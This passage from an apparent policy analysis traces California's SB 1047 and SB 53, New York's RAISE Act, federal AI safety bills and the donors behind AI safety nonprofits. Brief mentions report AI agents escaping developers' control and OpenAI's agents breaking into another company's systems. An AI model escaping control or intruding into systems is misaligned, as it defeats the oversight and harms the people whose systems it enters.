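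Suppose a company published a covered model and a stranger used 10^25 calculations to train it to attack power grids. The company would have had to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent this, even though it could not take back a file that thousands of people had downloaded. If the stranger had used 4 × 10^25 calculations, he would have become the responsible developer himself. Companies that publish their models therefore had a real objection, though a much narrower one than Li's.

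Encode recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the supporters' coalition. The union worried mainly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their work. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected that many of these actors knew little about catastrophic risk and would support anything that hurt AI. The union's letters were good evidence that many people distrusted AI companies, but weaker evidence that its members wanted this particular text.

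Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous (reprinted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting and was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and appointed a group of experts to advise him.

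The governor's first reason was that the bill looked only at expensive models. Astral Codex Ten went too far in calling this a pretext and doubting that anyone believed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote in 2025 that small developers could build risky models, and that they had taken the same position on SB 1047, though none of them was asking for stricter rules on startups. The governor's criticism was awkward for the sponsors, because the March text had covered cheaper models that performed as well, and they had dropped that clause to reassure startups.

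According to the blog, Newsom was probably repaying donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who had spent $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election. Conway apparently lobbied against the bill, but the rest is guesswork by supporters who had just seen it vetoed. An override was unlikely, because the bill's 49 votes in the Assembly were five short of the two-thirds needed.

### SB 53, a smaller bill

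After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 warned the companies that the next bill would be harsher because angrier people would write it. Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 up and passing the parts most people could accept, such as whistleblower protections or transparency rules. Wiener took a similar approach. The bill that a Senate committee approved in March 2025 offered little more than whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025).

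Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project, another safety nonprofit, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which was not among the bill's registered supporters in September. Calvin had moved from the center to Encode, bringing his experience from 2024. After Newsom's experts reported in June 2025, Wiener added rules on transparency and safety incidents. The table compares the final text with SB 1047.

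| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train | Same number of calculations, but most duties apply only to companies with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | State guidance and audits to check it | Company sets its own terms, publishes them and must follow them |
| Releasing a model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
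| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No rule |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required, but the company must say how far it used outside evaluators |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No rule |
| Updating the rules | State board may change which models are covered | State technology department may only advise the legislature |
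| Largest penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Nearly everyone who works on the models | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

The second bill, SB 53, set much smaller penalties than SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $100 million on computing power could have paid $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for the next. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it.

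Before SB 53, several developers had published safety policies, but any of them could drop its policy whenever a competitor pulled ahead. The law requires large developers to have a policy, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. But it sets no minimum for what the policy must contain, so a company that promises little can comply easily. SB 53 also goes further than SB 1047 in a few ways. For example, members of the public can report incidents to the state, and companies must send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

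Anthropic backed SB 53 early in September. Wiener's spokesman said that the company had also provided "technical assistance" on the text. Anthropic's letter of support praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It said the requirements matched what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and that without a law, competition could push them to do less. Philip Morris had similar reasons to want a regulator that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic's support looks less self-serving because SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most duties, which gives large ones little protection from newcomers. Anthropic had also ended up on the supporters' side of the much stricter SB 1047, but SB 53 itself cost the company almost nothing.

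### The cuts of September 2025

Between September 2 and 5, in the last weeks of the session, Wiener agreed to a long list of cuts. The bill lost its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which Newsom's experts had favored. The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The amended bill also newly barred cities and counties from writing their own rules on these models.

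The cuts to whistleblower protection caused the most regret. Earlier drafts covered every employee, contractor, board member and officer. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The governor's experts had recommended including contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

SB 53 gives some protection to people who report a danger before anyone is hurt, although the Public Press concluded that it does not. A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk that has not yet materialized, but the risk must be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Workers outside the safety teams also have some protection because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, California's general whistleblower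 law covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. An engineer on a product team could therefore report that the company was ignoring its own published safety policy, because SB 53 makes that illegal.

The serious gap in SB 53's whistleblower protections is conduct that is dangerous but legal. Suppose a contractor testing a chatbot finds that it will help a user plan a poisoning that could kill ten people, and the company's policy never mentions poisons. SB 53 does not protect the contractor, and it would not protect an employee either, because ten deaths fall short of its definition of a catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says even covered employees face long and expensive lawsuits, partly because the law does not provide compensatory or punitive damages.

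Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, defended the change, telling the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly against the companies. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on the danger to trade secrets, and that Encode took their concern seriously. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local group that had supported an early draft, said that if this was the only AI safety law California ever passed, it was "nowhere near good enough." The Signals Network, which represents tech industry whistleblowers, was also worried about the narrowing.

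Both groups were still on the official list of supporters when the committee heard the amended bill on September 11. Staff warned that some organizations might not have had time to update their positions, because the new text had appeared only the week before. The list therefore overstated support for the amended bill, at least for its whistleblower provisions.

The public still does not know who asked for which cut. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved, though it confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade association. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but withheld communications with Wiener and his staff, under an exemption that permits withholding but does not require it. SB 53 easily passes one part of the process test, since its sponsors were publicly known and experts had debated its principles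 in public for months. It does worse on the final bargaining, in which companies seem to have had a say that Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network did not.

Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a stronger one. That veto gave the sponsors good reason to accept the cuts. Their concession on contractors, whom Newsom's own experts had wanted to protect, is harder to justify. Gandhi's defense suggests that Encode conceded partly because the companies' argument persuaded it, not only because it lacked the votes.

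### New York, Utah and other states

States that took up AI safety after 2024 mostly followed the approach of California's SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, and found that all three would make the largest developers publish their safety policies. It attributed the move away from liability partly to the fight over SB 1047.

The RAISE Act, by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, was initially stronger than California's SB 53. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political committee with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring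 the bill into line with SB 53. Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out their entire bill and replaced it with language taken almost word for word from SB 53.

The Public Press reports that the bill's authors kept its stronger accountability and liability provisions before Hochul signed it in December. But New York's law adopted much of California's wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the two laws as sharing several definitions, including a rule that the deaths or damage must come from a single incident.

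A sponsor that settles for less in one state may set the terms in the next, where it has less control over how officials use its words. Drafters of model texts rarely discuss this risk. Encode and its partners accepted SB 53 as the most they could get from Newsom, and within three months OpenAI was using it to argue for a weaker law in New York than the one the legislature had already passed. SB 53 also helped New York, because Hochul could sign a law that companies were already preparing to follow.

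Illinois later passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315. In Utah, which Republicans control, Encode and the Secure AI Project supplied ideas for a 2026 bill, HB 286, and paid for campaign work such as polling or lobbyists. Groups with few local members can buy some of the help a union would get from its own organizers, but a legislator learns less from a hired lobbyist about what voters at home want. HB 286 does not seem to have become law, since accounts of state frontier AI laws in October 2026 list California, New York and Illinois but not Utah.

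In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold high-speed internet funding from states that kept them.

### A federal draft that nobody introduced

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington nonprofit, had first tried to get a bill through Congress. In 2024 it published a complete model bill to create a federal agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, but no member introduced it. The center was asking members to take on the largest technology companies over dangers few voters had heard of. The next year it was one of more than 50 organizations and companies that registered support for SB 53, which did not require licenses.

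The first federal text to get far came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act and invited criticism. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research nonprofit, called it the best federal framework yet. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he judged it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws.

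Seven weeks after the draft appeared, the two legislators introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*, LessWrong). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a national risk-based framework, and one cosponsor credited "civil society advocates" with input. The new bill would have overridden fewer state laws than the draft. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, it would still have overridden state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, which make up most of SB 53.

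Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verifiers for AI, endorsed the FRONTIER Act in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that the law should create a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real results. The bill relies on such verifiers, so Fathom's idea probably had some influence, but an endorsement does not show that Fathom wrote any of the text.

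Over the summer, AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents, and employees of AI companies spoke out about the dangers. The politics changed quickly. In September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators of both parties might introduce a bill within a week. On September 16 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the national arm of the economic group that had sponsored SB 1047 signed a joint letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signers ranged from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for three things:

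- safety standards that the government sets and can enforce
- mandatory, independent audits
- a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further

### Anthropic's draft

Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft bill, and *Politico* published a leaked copy on October 16, 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft required outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found some of the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security and on AI systems that escape containment. But safety groups attacked nearly everything else in the draft.

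Bullock objected that evaluators could certify themselves, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If the Commerce Department wanted to stop a dangerous model, it would have to persuade a federal court, and the judge would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. Calvin, now at Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry." He pointed out that the court had to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving it available might harm the public. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, criticized the draft for overriding state laws without giving the department power to write standards as the technology changed.

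Companies and nonprofits draft bills in similar ways. Anthropic circulated its text privately, and outside sponsors in California also write bills before the public sees them. Both kinds of drafter tend to give themselves a useful role or a lighter burden. SB 1047's covered guidance favored nonprofit experts, and Anthropic's court procedure favored developers. They differ in what they stand to gain, since a company that writes a weak rule may save a great deal of money, while a safety group that writes a bad one loses some of its reputation.

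In some respects Anthropic's draft was stronger than SB 53, the law Encode had sponsored a year earlier, which requires no audits and gives nobody the power to block a model. The main dispute was therefore about preemption. SB 53 left New York free to pass a stronger law, and New York did. Anthropic's bill would have overridden California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Weak federal rules do much more harm when states cannot add to them, so Calvin could accept Anthropic's help on SB 53 and oppose its federal draft without contradicting himself.

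Hashim blamed Anthropic's business interests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that the company feared the government might use its powers against Anthropic in particular. An AI company could reasonably worry that an official would block models for political reasons, and court review is the usual protection. But the draft could have kept the court and still let the department write standards. Within days Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The leak gave critics a chance to object before any legislator had adopted the text.

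### Three bills in December 2026

The legislators who wrote the next bills moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had by then revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, and the table compares them with the leaked company draft.

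| Subject | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
| Federal control before release | No binding safety standards | Government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards | No power to set standards |
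| Stopping a dangerous model | Government may block it | Government may block it | Commerce Secretary may block it | Commerce Department must win in court |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Overridden for frontier models |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the groups asked for in September. It would make developers liable for harm their models cause others through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. But most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay given that the politics of AI had changed completely in six months.

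None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The September letter was probably one cause, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the summer's incidents and the public alarm that followed. The shift may have lost the bills Republican votes. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three, and the bipartisan Senate bill expected in September had still not appeared.

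It is hard to say which nonprofits helped with these texts. Hashim and colleagues name no nonprofit drafter for any of them. Beyer said in the announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), that he, Jacobs and Maloy were still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders," which invites outside drafting but doesn't identify the drafters. Congress doesn't customarily name outside sponsors, as California's committee analyses do, so the public knows less about who shaped the federal bills than about who sponsored SB 53, even though the federal bills would do far more.

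Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for advanced models, as the Center for AI Policy had proposed in 2024. Nothing indicates that his staff used the center's draft. No member of Congress had sponsored the idea two years earlier, and what changed was mainly that more voters and legislators had come to believe in the danger.

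## Who pays the drafters, and what the money changes

The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit, proposed licenses two years before Senator Schiff introduced his licensing bill in December 2026, but it closed in 2025 after its donors left. Critics of nonprofit drafting often begin with the objection that voters did not choose the people who pay the lawyers and researchers writing these texts. How much this matters depends on what the money changes, and US tax law partly settles that by limiting which money can pay for which work.

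### What a charity may spend on a bill

A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of what it does, a vague standard. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead, under section 501(h) of the tax code. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the rates, which fall as a charity's spending grows. The table applies them to a group that spends $2 million a year.

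| Part of annual spending | Share that may go to lobbying | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

The 5 percent rate applies to spending above $1.5 million until the allowance reaches its $1 million cap, at $17 million of spending. At most a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). For the $2 million group, that is $62,500. A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that does so heavily over four years can lose its tax exemption.

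Drafting counts as lobbying if the group sends its text to a legislator or an aide and takes a view on it. *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers proposals that nobody has introduced yet, so a charity that emails its own draft bill to a senator is lobbying. A ballot measure is covered once its backers start circulating the petition.

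But a charity can do a lot of related work without using its lobbying allowance. It can publish a study that supports a pending bill and even names the undecided senators, as long as the study presents the facts fully and fairly and does not urge readers to write to anyone. It can advise a committee that asks in writing for its help. A request from a single senator is not enough, so a group that supplies language at a bill author's request is lobbying. A charity can also send an agency detailed rules for carrying out a law that has already passed. If S. 3741, the DNA screening bill, became law, charities could help write its details this way without using their allowances.

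The regulation gives the example of an organization that writes a safety code for electrical wiring, which electricians use and several states make mandatory. The money the organization spends on persuading the states counts toward the limit, but the money it spent on writing the code does not. The same would probably be true for an AI safety group that wrote testing standards for developers. So the limit restrains charities much more in pushing a particular text than in developing the ideas behind it.

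### Foundations and lobbying arms

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face stricter rules. They owe a tax on anything they spend on lobbying, and they may not earmark a grant for it, even by spoken agreement. But they may give a charity general support. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies on mental health law, and the foundation gives it a general grant. The grant remains lawful even if the charity spends it on lobbying.

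A foundation may also pay for a project that includes some lobbying. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a charity's project costs $200,000, including $20,000 for lobbying. A foundation that does not earmark its grant can give up to $180,000 without owing tax on it, but if it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000.

These rules are a reasonable protection against a foundation commissioning a particular bill, but they don't limit its power to choose which bill-writing groups survive.

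A group that wants to lobby without limit needs a 501(c)(4) organization, which is why the Center for AI Safety has a separate Action Fund. A 501(c)(4) can also take part in political campaigns, while the law bars charities from them, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). But the general support rule does not cover a foundation's grant to a 501(c)(4).

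Foundations have to list their grants on public tax returns, but a 501(c)(4) usually doesn't have to name its donors. This makes it easier for the public to trace money for research than money for lobbying, even though the lobbying money matters more to anyone trying to judge a bill.

### Three effects money could have

Donors might decide which groups exist, steer what those groups ask for, or simply back people who already agree with them, and each of these would leave different evidence.

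| Effect of money | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Decides which groups exist | Groups that lose a funder close, and legislators stop hearing their proposals |
| Steers what groups ask for | Positions change after a new donor arrives, or a group goes quiet when the donor's interests are at stake |
| Backs people who already agree | Positions are older than the grants and survive the loss of them |

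Outsiders often cannot tell whether a donor is steering a group or agrees with it, because in both cases the two want the same thing. It helps to know whether the group took its position before it received the money, and what it did when its stated aims conflicted with its donor's interests.

Donors can skew a debate even when they fund only groups that already agree with them. If a donor supports ten groups that sincerely want strict rules for AI, and nobody supports the five that want something else, legislators hear only one side, although every funded group is independent. Hall and Deardorff described lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already share a group's goals. Donors subsidize groups in the same way, and both kinds of subsidy affect which goals get attention.

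### Who funds AI safety

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers, estimates from public records that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, in 226 grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed about $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. By these rough figures, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70 percent of the money from the funders listed.

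Much of this money pays for technical research unrelated to bills. For example, Coefficient Giving gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which later helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defends such grants by arguing that governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

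Tallinn has more specific legislative goals. The bulletin lists his priorities as certificates for data centers, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, labeling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. Several resemble provisions in the bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow. The resemblance is weak evidence that he steered the drafting, because AI safety researchers had proposed such measures for years, and a donor who shares their worries would want the same things.

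Funding is coming from more sources. The bulletin expects Coefficient Giving to give about $1 billion for AI safety in 2026, Longview $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, $250 million. Coefficient Giving's share would then be a little over half. That makes the field less dependent on one couple but more dependent on AI companies. Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. TNW notes that if those companies lost value, the budget for checking on them would shrink too.

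Donors who own AI shares also stand to lose from strict laws. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Berger told an interviewer, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He has some support from the events of October 2026, when Anthropic's draft bill leaked and safety advocates attacked nearly every part of it. That is hard to explain if funding from people close to the company had led advocates to act on its behalf.

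### Red states and out-of-state money

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, has published the most detailed reporting on who pays for AI safety bills in the states. Its article *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) covers the work of Encode and the Secure AI Project, two sponsors of California's SB 53, in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee.

Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of the group's money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, a liberal donor. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and its policy director also worked there.

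In January 2026 the two groups hired the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other, and a Republican introduced a bill on AI safety plans on January 15. By mid-March they had together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there, not counting staff time. In January Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, and days later he introduced a bill that both groups supported. In Tennessee they ran a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, although they are based in Washington and San Francisco. They also paid for polls, and Encode used the results in mass text messages asking Utah voters to press their legislators.

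Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with policymakers of both parties. The Secure AI Project also said it supports legislators of both parties, and that legislators initiate much of the contact because the public overwhelmingly wants AI safeguards.

The partisan part of the *Examiner*'s case is weak. A donor who wanted to help Democrats would gain little from bills that let Republicans take credit for regulating AI, and the groups promoted similar safety plans in all three states and in California. This consistency across parties suggests that the donors found people who already agreed with them.

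The campaign check is more troubling. A bill on safety plans takes more than a few days to write, so Fiefia had probably agreed to carry it before the money came. That fits the subsidy theory better than bribery. But a voter in Utah who saw only the bill would not know that its supporters had paid for the poll, the text messages and part of Fiefia's campaign. The Secure AI Project also does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check its independence. It may have nothing to hide, since its leaders' careers suggest that they held these views long before they founded it.

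### The group that lost its donors

The best evidence on whether donors decide which groups exist is the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that openly asked Congress for binding rules on the most advanced AI. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for funding on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The center had ten staff and needed about $1.6 million a year. It had $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month.

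In 2025, Open Philanthropy, Longview and six other funders and individual donors gave the center nothing, though a year earlier donors had written it six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. According to Green-Lowe, none of the funders who declined shared a specific criticism of its work. Some said they had seen more promising opportunities, or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safe. Others had heard from third parties that the center was not worth funding. The center closed, partly because of its own hiring mistakes.

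The center's budget was about 0.4 percent of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety that year, so the funders could easily have afforded it. Their reasons also suggest that a group with eight possible funders may not have eight independent chances. If several funders relied on the same third parties, one unfavorable opinion could lead to several refusals.

Tax law made the center's position worse. As a 501(c)(4), it could not rely on the rule that protects a foundation's general support for a charity. Green-Lowe was trying to set up a charitable partner, for which a donor had pledged money, but the IRS had delayed approval indefinitely.

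It is less clear whether funders rejected the center because of what it wanted. One reader of the appeal suggested that big funders avoid groups that might slow AI down because they own shares in AI companies or are close to people who do. The reader was unsure, and named Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had funded the center, as a clear exception. Another reader, who works in government relations, thought that press coverage tying advocates to their billionaire donors had made giving riskier. If so, scrutiny meant to protect the public from hidden influence may have helped close a group that was unusually open about its aims.

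There is little sign that donors influenced the center's own bill. In April 2025 the center published a new version that relied more on private auditors and less on a federal agency. Green-Lowe said the change was meant to attract Republicans, who had just won control of Congress. The center was also losing donors at the time, so nobody seems to have paid for the change.

Green-Lowe's main argument for the center was that a crisis would one day make Congress want a strong AI law, and somebody should have one ready. That moment came in the summer of 2026, after the loss of a funder had closed the center. Legislators still wrote three strong bills, one of which included licensing. The center's idea survived without its funding, at least once events had made the idea popular. Donors probably have more power over what Congress hears in quiet years, when few people would work on such a bill unless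 someone paid them.

### Industry's nonprofits

AI companies and their investors also pay for nonprofits, some of which voters could mistake for citizens' groups. Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, which Build American AI, as a nonprofit, does not have to do. Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertisements for a single federal standard instead of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

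Organizers at several child safety nonprofits told the *San Francisco Standard* that the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition had asked them to endorse a set of policies without telling them that OpenAI's lawyers had founded it and OpenAI funded it. The policies closely resembled a California proposal that OpenAI had backed. Wilkins, who summarized the *Standard*'s reporting in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, wrote that the proposal would have shielded AI companies from liability. At least two organizations withdrew when they learned of OpenAI's role. Josh Golin of the children's group Fairplay had already declined to join because he had discovered who was behind the coalition. He said OpenAI should not be the one to decide how it may deal with children.

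Wilkins calls the coalition a front group, and the label is fair if the organizers' account is accurate. OpenAI created a group that held its position from the start, so it did not need to change an existing group's position, and then asked real advocates to endorse the new group. The two withdrawals also show that the source of the money changed how informed people judged the same text. Those who withdrew had read and supported the proposals, but changed their minds when they learned who had written them. That was reasonable, because an advocate with little time relies partly on the good faith of whoever sends the draft.

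Safety groups that do not name their own donors are open to a similar criticism when they complain about this. But the Secure AI Project's supporters in state legislatures know which organization they are dealing with and what it wants, even if they don't know who pays for it. The members of the child safety coalition did not know they were working with the company they wanted to regulate.

### What each side spent in 2026

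The largest sums went to elections, which matter to drafters because a bill needs legislators willing to sponsor it. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). On the other side, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It has three affiliated political committees, one for each party and one for both.

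| | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
| Announced fundraising | Over $140 million by April | $80 million by the end of June |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million each | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Super PAC spending on races by November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million, including allied groups |

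The spending figures come from Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), which uses federal filings. In October, Curi had put the safety side's total at $48 million, a higher figure because it also includes individuals' donations to candidates, while Gage counted only super PACs' independent spending. Gage's safety-side figure includes groups that were funded by teachers' unions and Democratic donors and that care more about corporate power than about catastrophic risk.

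So the side that raised more money spent less of it on candidates. The fundraising totals probably include pledges and money for issue advertising, which the campaign spending figures exclude. Brockman, OpenAI's president, also canceled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

Some of this money went for or against legislators who had carried AI safety bills. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress, and he lost. Yet the group supported the weaker version of the act that the governor signed, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger one. Public First Action's network backed Scott Wiener, who carried SB 1047 and SB 53 and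 won a seat in Congress in November.

The subsidy theory explains how a subsidy helps a legislator do what he already wants, but not how an $8 million campaign might make others afraid to back a strong bill. Jacob Eliosoff runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He told Curi that he started giving because he had watched crypto companies' money shape candidates' positions in 2024 and did not want politicians to be afraid to speak about AI. Other new donors include researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, raised $11.7 million.

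The warning may be weaker now. By Gage's count, Leading the Future was on the losing side in all three competitive general-election races it chose. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, and most of the Republicans whom Public First Action's network backed lost too. The results reflect the mood of voters more than either side's money.

Anthropic's gifts are the hardest to classify. CNBC reported that the company let Public First Action spend its first $20 million only on educating the public, not on campaigns. The restriction has limited force, because it frees the group's other money for elections. Anthropic wants some regulation, and it also wrote a draft bill that would have overridden state laws. Public First Action has fought attempts to override state laws, but in July its head, Brad Carson, said that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order"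 if Congress passed comprehensive rules. His view is close to Anthropic's, but it is also common in Washington, so the similarity does not show that the company's money shaped it.

### When the government is the donor

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accused the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit that had received federal grants, of hiding its work on state AI bills. The R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work* describes the dispute from the side of the forum's critics.

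The forum had helped a working group of state legislators who were developing similar bills on AI and discrimination. The bills would have required developers to share information about their systems with the companies that used them, and required those companies to assess the risk of bias. Jules Polonetsky, the forum's chief executive, called it a "neutral facilitator." In February 2025 he announced that the forum was leaving the working group because it wanted people to keep seeing it as politically neutral. Virginia's governor later vetoed that state's bill, and a Texas legislator sharply cut back his own.

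Public money raises a special problem because taxpayers who oppose a bill cannot stop giving, which is why federal rules already forbid grantees to spend grant money on lobbying. The charge of hidden influence would be serious if the grants had paid for the bills, but a grant for one project does not show that the money paid for another. The bills also did not look like the work of a group serving one side. Consumer advocates disliked them because a company could avoid the requirements by having a person review the AI's decisions, while the software company Workday, which is being sued over alleged discrimination by its hiring tool, supported the effort.

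The stronger criticism is of the drafters' claim to be neutral, since a group that helps legislators in many states write similar bills has already decided that those states should pass something. The CDC's support for the model emergency health law of 2001 was easier to defend, because the government had openly asked for the draft.

### Reich's case against big philanthropy, and for it

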